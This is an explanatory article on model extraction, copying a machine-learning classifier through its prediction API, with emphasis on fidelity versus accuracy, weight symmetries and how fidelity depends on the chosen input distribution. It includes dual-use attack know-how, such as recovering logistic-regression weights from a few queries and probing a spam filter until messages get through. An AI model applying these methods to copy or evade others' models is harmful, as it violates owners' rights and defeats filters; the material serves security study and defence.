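# Fidelity extraction: copying a machine-learning model together with its errors

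## Background: copying a model through its answers

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its answers, as any customer of an online prediction service can. The copier cannot see the model's code, the numbers inside it or its training data, but with enough pairs of inputs and answers, they can build another model that does the same work. Security researchers mostly study this as an attack, and also call it model stealing.

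Someone copying a model may only need a copy that is right as often as the original, or they may want one that gives the same answer as the original on each input. Fidelity extraction aims to produce the second kind of copy, including the original's errors. For example, if the original mistakes a harmless mole for a melanoma, the copy should too. The original is called the target (some papers write "victim" or "oracle"), and the copy is called the surrogate. A query is one input sent to the target, together with the answer that comes back.

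### What a classifier computes

Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image represented as a long list of pixel values, and assigns a score to each of a fixed set of classes. The class with the highest score is the top label, which is what people usually mean by the model's answer. In a neural network, the raw scores, or logits, can be any real numbers. Softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. If an image gets logits of 2 for cat, 1 for fox and 0 for dog, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the top label doesn't change.

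A classifier's inputs can be treated as points in a space. The classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each top label, and the decision boundary is where regions with different labels meet. A simple spam filter, for example, may be a linear classifier that gives each feature of an email a weight and blocks the email if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold. A linear classifier's boundary is flat (a straight line if there are only two features), while a neural network's can bend and fold. Two classifiers with the same boundary and the same labels on each side of it agree on every top label, even if their scores differ.

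To train the model, a developer collects examples with their true labels, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those labels (the loss), and adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss. Test accuracy is the share of examples held back from training for which the model's most probable label is the true one. Because it is an average, it does not show which inputs the model gets wrong. In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of model stealing, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2022) warn that equal accuracy in a target and its surrogate can be a coincidence, since the two may still disagree on individual inputs.

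### What a prediction service returns

How much a copier can learn from a query depends on what the service sends back. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish five levels, which for the cat picture would look like this:

| Type of answer | What comes back |
| --- | --- |
| Label only | cat |
| Label and score | cat, 0.67 |
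| Top-*k* scores (here *k* = 2) | cat 0.67, fox 0.24 |
| All scores | cat 0.67, fox 0.24, dog 0.09 |
| Logits | cat 2, fox 1, dog 0 |

A label alone shows which side of the decision boundary an input is on, but not how close it is to the boundary. Probabilities give much more information. If the service reports them precisely enough, they are almost as good as logits, because the logits can be recovered from them up to a constant added to every logit, which softmax removes.

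Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, examined five machine-learning platforms and found that four returned confidence scores along with the label. Withholding the scores, the obvious defence, makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it, at least for the fairly small models in that study. Using labels alone, the researchers needed up to 100 times more queries for some types of model, but their surrogates still matched the targets on more than 99% of the input space.

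### Two routes to a copy

Learning-based extraction uses the target model as a source of labels. The copier sends inputs to the target, records the answers, and trains a surrogate on the resulting pairs. The copier then uses further queries, kept out of training, to check how well the two models agree. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that the surrogate need not have the target's internal design. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes "data-free" variants, in which the copier generates artificial inputs and uses the target's answers to improve the next batch. When real data is plentiful, few queries may be enough to train a good classifier. Jagielski and colleagues gave a simulated copier the 73,257 training images of SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits, without the labels. The copier queried the target on only 250 of them and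 used a training method that also learns from unlabelled images. The surrogate reached 95.82% test accuracy, against 97.36% for the target.

This is close to distillation, a standard and legitimate technique in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student learns from the teacher's probabilities because they contain more information than the true label, such as that the cat in the picture looks more like a fox than like a dog. Developers often flatten the probabilities first, raising each to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to sum to 1, where *T* is the "temperature". At *T* = 1.5, which Jagielski and colleagues used in one of their extraction experiments, the cat picture's 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15, so the runner-up classes count for more in training. The developer usually owns the teacher, can query it without limit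 and can read its logits, whereas a copier has to pay for queries and take whatever type of answer the service offers. Their aims can also differ. A developer will normally be pleased if the student corrects one of the teacher's mistakes, but a copier who wants fidelity will count that as a defect.

Direct recovery skips training and computes the target's weights from its answers. The easiest case is logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes that outputs the probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*w*·*x* + *β*)), where *x* is the input, *w* the list of weights and *β* a constant. Rearranging gives ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *β*, which is linear in the unknowns *w* and *β*. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for them, provided the equations are independent. For example, suppose a model with two features returns 0.27 for the input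 (0, 0). The left-hand side converts this to −1, so *β* = −1. The input (1, 0) returns 0.73, which converts to +1, so the first weight is 2. The input (0, 1) returns 0.12, which converts to −2, so the second weight is −1. The copier can now reproduce the model's answer on every input, including its mistakes, without having seen a true label.

Neural networks are much harder to solve this way. Jagielski and colleagues did it for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. As the input moves steadily along a straight line, the output of such a network changes at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off. The resulting change in slope gives the copier most of the information needed to compute that unit's weights. The method requires logits reported as 64-bit numbers, which is much more detail than a typical service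 provides.

The two routes overlap a little. With more than two classes, the equations for logistic regression have no neat algebraic solution, so Tramèr and colleagues solved them numerically by minimising a loss on the target's probabilities, which is a form of training. This still works for logistic regression because the loss (with a standard extra term) has a single lowest point. For a neural network, the procedure can produce a surrogate that fits the collected answers but differs from the target. When Tramèr and colleagues tested it on a small network with 2,225 parameters, 2,225 queries produced a surrogate that matched the target on 98.68% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. Jagielski and colleagues class that attack as learning.

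### From spam filters to fidelity

The earliest extraction attack that Oliynyk and colleagues list is from Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005). It imagines a spammer who sends messages to a test account and learns only whether the filter blocks each one. The spammer starts with one blocked message and one that got through, then changes the blocked message's features to match the other's, one at a time, until the filter lets it through. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight. The spammer then finds a message just at the threshold and varies each of the other features until the filter's decision changes. How far a feature has to change gives its weight relative to that of the first feature. Relative weights are enough, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number does not move the boundary.

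That works for features that vary continuously. In a real filter, a feature is often the presence or absence of a word. Lowd and Meek proved that for such features, determining whether a given one can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. But a spammer doesn't need a perfect model of the filter to find a message that gets through with few changes. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and let a simulated spammer add or disguise words from a list of 23,000. The median successful disguise took 23 word changes and 261,000 queries against one filter, and 10 changes and 119,000 queries against the other.

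Tramèr and colleagues treated the copy as valuable in itself. By 2016 a company could upload data to a cloud platform, have a model trained on it and, on some platforms, charge others for each prediction. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, extracting a two-class logistic regression, which took 41 queries on average, would cost less than ten cents. The copier could then make predictions for free. The researchers tested extraction on live services, using models they had trained in their own accounts in place of a customer's. On Amazon's platform, a model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries to copy, and one trained on census records took 1,485. On the platform BigML, two decision trees, which classify by a series of branching questions, took 1,150 and 4,013. All four copies agreed with their targets on every input tested.

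Tramèr and colleagues measured a surrogate's agreement with the target, which they called "extraction accuracy". They noted in a footnote that a surrogate might predict the true labels better than the target does and still match the target badly. This distinction mattered little while surrogates were nearly exact. It matters much more for large neural networks, where learning-based copies are imperfect and one has to ask whether their differences from the target make them more or less accurate.

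Jagielski and colleagues (preprint 2019, USENIX Security 2020) based their classification of attacks on the distinction between accuracy, which means giving correct answers, and fidelity, which means matching the target's answers even when they are wrong. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates the distinction with red crosses and blue dots on a plane. The target is a straight line that should separate them but leaves two crosses and two dots on the wrong side. A slightly different line that leaves the same four points on the wrong side has perfect fidelity on these points. A line that separates all the crosses from all the dots is a better classifier but a worse copy. Jagielski and colleagues wrote that most earlier work had pursued accuracy, and argued that fidelity is often just as important, depending on what the copier wants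 the surrogate for.

### The term "digital twin"

Researchers use many names for the copy. Oliynyk and colleagues call it a "substitute model" and list eleven alternatives from other papers, including clone, knockoff, copycat network and student. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, also use "substitute model", and use "functionally equivalent copy" for a surrogate meant to reproduce the target's entire behaviour. "Digital twin" is not on Oliynyk and colleagues' list and does not seem to have any established use in research on extraction.

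The term "digital twin" comes from engineering, where it means a virtual counterpart of a physical object, kept in step with it by a flow of data. *A White-Box Adversarial Attack Against a Digital Twin* (Patterson, Parmar and colleagues, 2022) cites a NASA roadmap's definition of a highly realistic simulation of a vehicle or system that draws on sensor updates and fleet history to "mirror the life of its twin". The paper's own example is a neural network trained on readings from a vehicle's engine, transmission, fuel system and brakes. The researchers attack this network but do not copy it.

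In extraction, a digital twin is a surrogate meant to give the same output as its target on every possible input, even if its weights differ. The term fits how closely the two should match, but an engineer's digital twin keeps receiving data from the original object, while a surrogate is fixed once the queries stop. If the owner then retrains the target, the surrogate is still a copy of the old version. Lowd and Meek raised this issue in 2005, when they asked how useful a spammer's knowledge of a filter would be after the filter had changed.

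## Four goals of copying, from identical weights to equal accuracy

A digital twin must be functionally equivalent to its target. Jagielski and colleagues rank four possible goals of copying, including functional equivalence, from strictest to loosest. In the table below, *f* is the target, *g* the surrogate, *x* an input and *y* its true label.

| Goal | Formula | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact extraction | *g* = *f*, weight for weight | The surrogate has the target's architecture and all of its weights |
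| Functionally equivalent extraction | *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for all *x* | The surrogate gives the target's output on every possible input |
| Fidelity extraction | maximise Pr[*S*(*g*(*x*), *f*(*x*)) = 1], with *x* drawn from *D* | The two models' answers match as often as possible on inputs from a chosen distribution |
| Task accuracy extraction | maximise Pr[top label of *g*(*x*) = *y*], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from the task | The surrogate gives the true label as often as possible |

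"Every possible input" includes inputs no ordinary user would send, such as random static submitted to a classifier of skin lesions. In the fidelity formula, *D* is the reference distribution and *S* is the similarity function, which equals 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. Jagielski and colleagues counted two answers as matching if they had the same top label. The fidelity score depends on the copier's choice of both *D* and *S*.

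A surrogate is either functionally equivalent to its target or not, but fidelity and accuracy are percentages, so a copier can partly achieve them. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes fidelity as using the target's answer in place of the dataset's label.

Not everyone uses these names the same way. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) calls two classifiers "ε-functionally equivalent" if their labels agree with probability at least 1 − *ε* on a stated distribution. In the table's terms, that is a fidelity of at least 1 − *ε*. The paper's surrogates agreed with the targets on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs, which is high fidelity on that distribution but not agreement on every input.

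### Why answers cannot reveal the exact weights

Two networks can have different weights and compute the same function. For example, one network has a single input *x* and a single hidden ReLU unit. The unit multiplies *x* by 3, subtracts 6 and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then doubles the result, so its output is 2·ReLU(3*x* − 6). A second network with different weights computes 1·ReLU(6*x* − 12). Both return 18 at *x* = 5, 6 at *x* = 3, and 0 at *x* = 2 or below.

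This works because ReLU(*cz*) = *c*·ReLU(*z*) for any positive number *c*. Multiplying the weights and the constant going into a unit by *c*, and dividing the weight coming out by *c*, leaves the function unchanged. Since *c* can take infinitely many values, infinitely many networks give the same answers, and no number of queries will show which of them the owner has. A negative *c* can change the function. With *c* = −1 the network becomes −2·ReLU(−3*x* + 6), which returns −6 at *x* = 1 instead of 0.

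Queries also can't reveal the order of the units, because a layer passes on a weighted sum of their outputs, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Sixteen units can be arranged in about 21 trillion orders. A network may also contain dead neurons, which never contribute to the output. If every input is a pixel value between 0 and 1, a unit that computes ReLU(−*x* − 1) always outputs zero. The owner could change its outgoing weight or delete it without changing any of the network's answers, so nobody can determine even the number of units by querying the target.

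Networks that compute the same function form an equivalence class. A copier can learn at most which class the target belongs to from its answers, and any network in that class works as a copy. Jagielski and colleagues therefore call exact extraction a "strawman" and include it only to mark the strictest end of the scale.

Other kinds of network have the same problem in a different form. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that reordering units preserves the network's output whatever function they apply, but continuous rescaling does not for smooth functions such as tanh. However, because tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*), reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit also leaves the network's output unchanged.

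How closely a network's answers determine its weights depends on the network. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that nearly every ReLU architecture has a region of weight settings in which reordering and rescaling the hidden units are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters. Each hidden unit has one free scale, so a copier has 10 independent quantities to find. The paper also constructs networks in which removing any neuron would change the function, but whose weights can still vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without affecting the output.

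In *SNIFF*, Breier, Jap and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who owns a device running the target model and can disturb its circuits, for instance with a laser, so that one intermediate value changes sign. An ordinary customer of a prediction service doesn't have this physical access. The attacker compares the outputs with and without the disturbance to solve for the weight involved. The researchers recovered weights to within 10⁻¹³ and describe this as exact extraction, though only the network's last layer was secret and the earlier layers came from a public model.

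If a service returns only labels, even more surrogates can match its answers. As Ito and colleagues point out, multiplying all the logits by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, preserves every label. For the cat picture with logits of 2, 1 and 0, a surrogate with logits of 4, 2 and 0 also answers "cat", but its probability for cat is 0.87 instead of 0.67. A surrogate that doubles the logits on every input is functionally equivalent to the service if the service returns only labels, but not if it returns probabilities. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) therefore widens the definition to count two models as equivalent if their outputs differ by a fixed positive factor.

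### Which goal implies which

Two models with identical weights give identical outputs, provided both do their arithmetic in the same way. If their outputs are identical on every input, fidelity is 1 on every distribution, for any similarity function that counts identical answers as a match.

A copy with a fidelity of 1 on every distribution is functionally equivalent to the original, at least in whatever respect the similarity function compares. For each input, some distribution puts all its probability on that input, so the two models must match on every input. A fidelity of 1 on a single distribution does not guarantee functional equivalence, because the models may still differ on inputs that never occur in it.

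In Jagielski and Papernot's picture of red crosses and blue dots, the faithful copy is a line close to the target's that divides the drawn points in the same way. The two models would still give opposite answers for any new point that fell between their lines, so a functionally equivalent copy would have to match the target's line exactly. The more accurate copy disagrees with the target only on the four points that the target gets wrong. If there were 40 points, it would have 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity.

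High accuracy therefore implies neither functional equivalence nor high fidelity. A surrogate that is always right matches the target only where the target is right, so the goals of accuracy and fidelity coincide only when the target makes no errors on the task. Disagreement can be greater when both models make errors, since two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on as many as 20% if their errors fall on different inputs. A surrogate with a fidelity of 1 on the task's own inputs has the same accuracy as the target, so a perfect copy of a classifier that is right 60% of the time is also right 60% of the time.

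### Hard cases for the name "digital twin"

It is easy to make a surrogate that agrees with its target on all natural data, meaning the kind of input people really send, but differs elsewhere. If a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every image of a handwritten digit, changing the weight attached to that pixel never affects the answer for those images, but an image with a white corner might get a different label. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) gives the general rule that changes to a network's input weights don't affect its outputs on the data if they lie in directions along which the data never varies. Similarly, *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's answers, warns that a surrogate can match a decision tree closely on natural test data and still miss branches which that data never reaches.

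Surrogates made by training also tend to differ more from the target on unnatural inputs. Jagielski and colleagues' surrogates of a clothing classifier agreed with it on about 93% of test images but only about 60% of images made of random pixels.

A surrogate that matches the original model on all natural data has a fidelity of 1 on that data, but it should not be called a digital twin, because it may differ from the original on other inputs. "Normal use" is only a guess about what people will send later, and an attacker may choose abnormal inputs on purpose.

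Copies with high fidelity scores can also differ from one another. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) extracted classifiers trained on US census records, then made 5,000 variants of each surrogate by randomly switching off a small share of its units. With one of their two extraction methods, fidelity stayed above 0.91 on all three tasks: predicting income, employment and whether a person had moved house. Yet on the income task, switching off at most 3% of units could produce a variant that gave 8 to 10% of people a different prediction than the reference model did.

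Between 20% and 100% of people received conflicting predictions from the variants. This range needs some discounting because it includes anyone for whom even one variant in 5,000 disagreed. On the house-moving task, the figure was at least 40%, although at the same low rates hardly any single variant differed noticeably from the reference. The variants also came from perturbing one surrogate rather than from repeating the extraction. Still, the result for the income task shows that two surrogates with similar fidelity can treat a fair number of individuals differently.

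A surrogate can be more accurate than its target. Suppose the target gets 100 of 1,000 two-class inputs wrong, and the surrogate corrects 30 of those errors but adds 10 of its own. Its accuracy is 92%, against the target's 90%, and its fidelity is 96%, because corrections and new errors both count as mismatches. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), which studies quantised language models (copies that store each weight in fewer bits to save memory), calls the corrections "leapfrogs" and the new errors "drops". *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that the two nearly balanced in quantised models, so accuracy hardly moved while many individual answers changed. The surrogate with 92% accuracy may be a better product than its target, but neither it nor a surrogate whose leapfrogs and drops cancel out exactly is a twin of the target.

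Models with identical weights can still give different answers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same language models, with the same weights, on 12 combinations of graphics processor type, number of processors and batch size. The models always chose the most probable next word or word fragment rather than sampling at random. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems still varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. In a 32-bit format, it didn't vary at all on those problems. The differences arise because computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different hardware adds in different orders. In one example, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one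 run but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so the model chose different words and the two answers diverged from that point.

Because of rounding, a model may not even be functionally equivalent to itself if "the same output" is taken literally. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, allow for this by calling *f* and *g* (*ε*, *δ*)-functionally equivalent when Pr[|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ *ε*] ≥ 1 − *δ*. This means the outputs differ by at most *ε*, except on at most a share *δ* of inputs. They extracted a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters whose outputs stayed within 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003, of the target's in the worst case. Even with differences this small, the top labels can differ where two classes are almost tied.

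A sensible standard for a twin is that its outputs should differ from the target's no more than the target's own outputs change when its owner moves it to another machine. A copy with identical weights usually meets this standard if it also uses the same number format. If the target runs in 32 bits and the copy in 16, the copy may produce differences that the target never shows, in which case it isn't quite a twin even though every weight is right.

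The last case is a target whose owner adds noise to its answers, a known defence against extraction. The copier's goal must then specify whether to copy the model or the service. If the owner draws fresh noise for each query, and the noise averages out to zero, the copier can approximate the model's own output by sending the same input repeatedly and taking the mean of the answers. A hundred repeats make the typical error ten times smaller. If the owner always adds the same noise for the same input, repeating the query doesn't help. Jagielski and colleagues also list a defence that samples the model's parameters from a distribution, in which case the service may have no single model to copy.

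The fidelity formula also gives odd results for noisy services. If a service with two classes flips its model's label at random on 5% of queries, a noise-free copy of the model matches the service 95% of the time. A copy that also flips 5% of its labels, independently, behaves exactly as the service does but matches it only 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Equivalence here has to mean that the copy and the service give each answer with the same probability on every input. By that definition, the copy that flips labels is a digital twin of the service, and the noise-free copy is a digital twin of the model. If the noise is fixed for each input, a copier who sees only the service's answers can aim only for a twin of the service. Only the owner, who can see the answers before the noise is added, can measure how far that copy is from the model.

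## How fidelity is defined and measured over an input distribution

A figure such as "98% fidelity" means little without the reference distribution *D* and the similarity function *S* used to compute it. The figure is also an estimate, because fidelity is defined as the probability of a match on an input drawn from *D* but is measured on a finite sample.

### One target and three surrogates

Suppose each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the true label is 1 from 0.50 up and 0 below that. The target is slightly wrong and switches at 0.60. Surrogate A switches at 0.50, so it is always right. Surrogate B switches at 0.62 and surrogate C at 0.58. Each surrogate disagrees with the target only on inputs that lie between their two thresholds. Fidelity, with matching labels as the similarity function, is then:

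| Reference distribution | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Uniform from 0.55 to 0.65 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| No inputs between 0.40 and 0.70 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, A disagrees with the target on a stretch of length 0.10, and B and C each disagree on a stretch of length 0.02. In the second row, all inputs fall within a stretch of length 0.10 around the target's threshold. A disagrees on half of it (0.55 to 0.60), and B and C each disagree on a fifth. In the last row, no input falls where A, B or C disagrees with the target, so A looks like a perfect copy even though its threshold is far from the target's. B and C have the same fidelity in every row, although they err on opposite sides of the target's threshold and so don't inherit the same errors.

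The models are the same in all three rows. A copier who wanted to report high fidelity could choose the third distribution, while a sceptical owner could choose the second.

### What counts as a match

The usual similarity function compares the two models' top labels, and Jagielski and colleagues left all others to future work. If the service returns scores, the copier can compare more. It can measure what fraction of the *k* highest-scoring classes the two models share. Tramèr and colleagues used the total variation distance between the two models' probabilities. This is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½Σ|*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *g*ᵢ(*x*)|, so it runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap.

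The choice can reverse the order of two surrogates. Suppose the reference distribution consists of two equally likely pictures, and the models give these probabilities for cat, fox and dog:

| | Clear picture | Ambiguous picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.45, 0.43, 0.12 |
| Surrogate K | 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.43, 0.45, 0.12 |
| Surrogate L | 0.97, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.95, 0.02, 0.03 |

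K's probabilities are nearly the target's, but on the ambiguous picture the small difference is enough to change its answer from cat to fox. L always answers cat, as the target does, but is far too confident, and it ranks dog above fox. The scores come out as follows:

| Similarity function | K | L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same top label | 50% | 100% |
| Overlap of the top two labels | 100% | 50% |
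| Average total variation distance (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.40 |

L is the better copy for someone who needs only the label, while K is better for someone who needs the target's confidence. Jagielski and colleagues mention membership inference as an example of the second use. It involves working out from a model's answers whether a particular record was in its training data. This works better if the surrogate closely reproduces the target's confidence, so label agreement is a poor measure for that purpose.

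Strictly, only the first of these functions fits the formula, because *S* has to be 1 or 0. For the others, a copier can average the overlap or distance over *D*, or choose a tolerance and count two answers as matching if the distance between them is below it. Carlini and colleagues use a tolerance in their (*ε*, *δ*) definition of functional equivalence.

An average distance can be very small even when the copier has too little information to determine the target's weights. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a classifier that recognised the faces of 40 people. It had 412,160 unknown parameters and they used only 41,216 equations, so many sets of weights would have fitted the answers equally well. The surrogate's probabilities were still within about 0.001 of the target's on average, both on test data and on uniformly random inputs.

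When one label is rare, label agreement can be high even if the surrogate never predicts that label. If a spam filter blocks 10 of 1,000 emails, a surrogate that never blocks anything agrees with it 99% of the time. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), which copies complicated models into readable decision trees, instead measures fidelity for two-class models with the F1 score. With blocking as the label of interest, F1 is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is the number of emails both models block, *b* the number only the surrogate blocks and *c* the number only the filter blocks. The formula leaves out emails that both let through. The surrogate that blocks nothing gets an F1 of 0. One that blocks eight of the ten emails the filter blocks, plus four others, gets 16/22, or 0.73, although it agrees with the filter on 99.4% of all emails.

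For a target that returns a number, such as the value of a house, requiring exact matches is too strict. *Interpreting Blackbox Models* instead uses the mean squared error between the two models' outputs. Another common measure is *R*², which divides that error by the variance of the target's outputs and subtracts the result from 1. A surrogate that always matches the target gets an *R*² of 1, and one that always returns the target's average output gets 0.

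*R*² depends on the reference distribution in two ways, because *D* affects both the error and the variance. Suppose a surrogate typically differs from the target's valuations by $10,000 everywhere. Across a city where the target's valuations have a standard deviation of $100,000, *R*² is 1 − (10/100)² = 0.99. On a street of similar houses, where the standard deviation is $12,500, it is 1 − (10/12.5)² = 0.36. The surrogate is no worse on that street in dollars, but there is less variation for it to explain. Someone quoting *R*² should really give the mean squared error as well. (None of these measures carries over easily to models that answer in text, since two replies can mean the same thing in different words.)

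### Which inputs to measure on

Natural data is the obvious reference distribution for a copier who wants to use the surrogate in place of the target, because such a copier cares about the inputs real users send. High fidelity is also relatively easy to reach on natural data. Jagielski and colleagues note that natural inputs tend to occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, and the copier only has to match the target there. They also suggest the natural distribution for membership inference, but with its outliers included. *SoK* reports that outliers and difficult examples repeatedly leak more than typical records in such attacks, so removing them from the test set would remove the inputs of most interest.

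Slightly perturbed data suits a copier looking for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Fidelity on such data can depend heavily on the size of the perturbation. In the threshold example, suppose natural inputs are spread evenly over 0 to 0.40 and 0.70 to 1. If each input moves by at most 0.05, none lands between 0.45 and 0.65, and fidelity stays at 100% for all three surrogates. If each moves by a random amount of up to 0.15 in either direction, some land in that range, and fidelity becomes 98.8% for A, 99.4% for B and 99.6% for C. B and C are no longer tied because more of the perturbed inputs land just above the target's threshold than just below it.

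Agreement on adversarial inputs alone is a different quantity from agreement on natural data, even if a paper calls both "fidelity". Oliynyk and colleagues and *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) use the term "transferability" for a closely related measure, the share of adversarial examples made to fool the surrogate that also fool the target. An example can transfer without the labels matching, as when an altered cat picture makes the surrogate answer "fox" and the target answer "dog". On examples that fool the surrogate, a matching label means the target is fooled too, so transferability is at least as high as label agreement. With two classes, there is only one wrong answer, so the two measures are equal.

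Uniform inputs give every part of the input space the same weight, whether or not anyone would send such inputs. Tramèr and colleagues measured every surrogate both ways. Their test error is the share of held-out test data on which surrogate and target disagree, and their uniform error is the same share for inputs drawn uniformly from the whole feature space. They found that 10,000 uniform inputs were enough for a stable estimate. For logistic regression both errors were often zero. For the small neural network described earlier, the results differed when queries were scarce:

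| Queries | Agreement on test data | Agreement on uniform inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

With 1,112 queries, the surrogate disagreed with the target on about three times as many uniform inputs as test inputs. Doubling the number of queries had halved the disagreement over the input space as a whole, but the test figures alone would show very little improvement.

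That network took about 100 features from census records. Uniform sampling is much less informative for images. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) estimated that, for a classifier of small photographs, a random input has a one in ten million chance of falling within the target's domain. A uniform sample of 10,000 images would almost certainly contain nothing like a photograph, so it would measure agreement only on random noise.

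Uniform inputs are most useful for decision trees. *SoK* prefers them for any claim that a surrogate has recovered the target's function, because natural test data can miss whole branches. It cites *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025), which measured fidelity on both a test set and 3,000 uniform inputs and found the same trends with both when comparing extraction methods. This agreement supports the ranking of the methods, but it doesn't show that a given surrogate has every branch.

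Uniform inputs can miss branches too. If an input reaches a branch only by passing ten yes-or-no tests, each of which halves the remaining space, that branch covers 1/1,024 of the space, and 3,000 uniform inputs have about a 5% chance of missing it. With 20 such tests, the branch covers about a millionth of the space, and the sample will miss it more than 99% of the time. Many real inputs might still reach that branch if, for instance, most loan applicants fall into a narrow range of ages, incomes and debts. Test data would then check the branch better, so it seems best to report fidelity on both test data and uniform inputs.

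A subgroup of the natural data, such as the patients at one hospital, can also serve as a reference distribution. Overall fidelity is the average of the fidelity in each subgroup, weighted by size, so a small group hardly affects it. If a surrogate matches the target on 99% of a group that makes up 95% of the data, and on 70% of the rest, its overall fidelity is 97.6%. If the overall disagreement is *u* and a group makes up a share *w* of the data, disagreement within the group can be as high as *u*/*w*. An overall fidelity of 98% therefore allows up to 40% disagreement in a group that makes up 5% of the data. Surrogate B in the threshold example reaches this limit, because all of its 2% disagreement falls within the tenth of the inputs between 0.55 and 0.65, where it disagrees with the target on 20% of inputs.

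Baltz and colleagues warn that an attacker who optimises only overall fidelity may get a copy that differs from the target in subpopulations close to the decision boundary. They compared predictions for white and Black people in their census data. One of their measures, equal opportunity, is the gap between the two groups in how often a model predicts a positive label for people whose true label is positive. This gap varied noticeably among their variants of the income surrogate. They didn't measure fidelity within each group, which would be a more direct check of their warning.

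### Queries come from a distribution too

The distribution of inputs a copier sends to the target, called the query distribution, can differ from the reference distribution. A copier with no medical records might query a diagnostic model with invented patients, yet want the surrogate to match the target on real ones. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) tested how much this difference lowers fidelity when a service explains each answer with a similar input that would get a different answer. A copier who knew only how common each feature's values were, not which values occur together, reached 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries. With no knowledge of the data distribution, fidelity was 7.79% lower than with this partial knowledge and 9.14% lower than with full knowledge.

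There is a limit to how much fidelity can change between two distributions. Write *D*(*x*) and *D*′(*x*) for the probabilities they give to input *x*, and let *M* be the set of inputs on which the surrogate and the target match. Fidelity is the total probability of *M*, so the difference between the two fidelities is the sum of *D*(*x*) − *D*′(*x*) over all *x* in *M*. This sum is largest if *M* contains exactly those inputs that are more likely under *D* than under *D*′. Both distributions add up to 1, so whatever *D* has in excess on those inputs, *D*′ has in excess on the others, and each excess is half of Σ|*D*(*x*) − *D*′(*x*)|. That half-sum is the total variation distance again, this time between distributions of inputs. Therefore:

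|fidelity on *D* − fidelity on *D*′| ≤ TV(*D*, *D*′)

For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums. The same argument applies to any similarity score between 0 and 1, such as the overlap of top labels, but not to *R*².

The bound is useful when the distributions are close. If 5% of a service's users start sending a new kind of input and the rest don't change, the total variation distance is at most 0.05, and a surrogate with 98% fidelity before the change has at least 93% after it. The bound is much less useful when the distributions are far apart. Between the uniform distribution on 0 to 1 and the one on 0.55 to 0.65, the distance is 0.9, so the bound allows a change of 90 percentage points. The actual change is 40 points for A and 18 for B. Between photographs and random pixels, the distance is close to 1, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

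The bound also applies to the query distribution as a whole, not to the queries the copier used to train the surrogate. The surrogate may have memorised the target's answers to those, so the copier has to measure fidelity on fresh inputs from the same distribution before using the bound.

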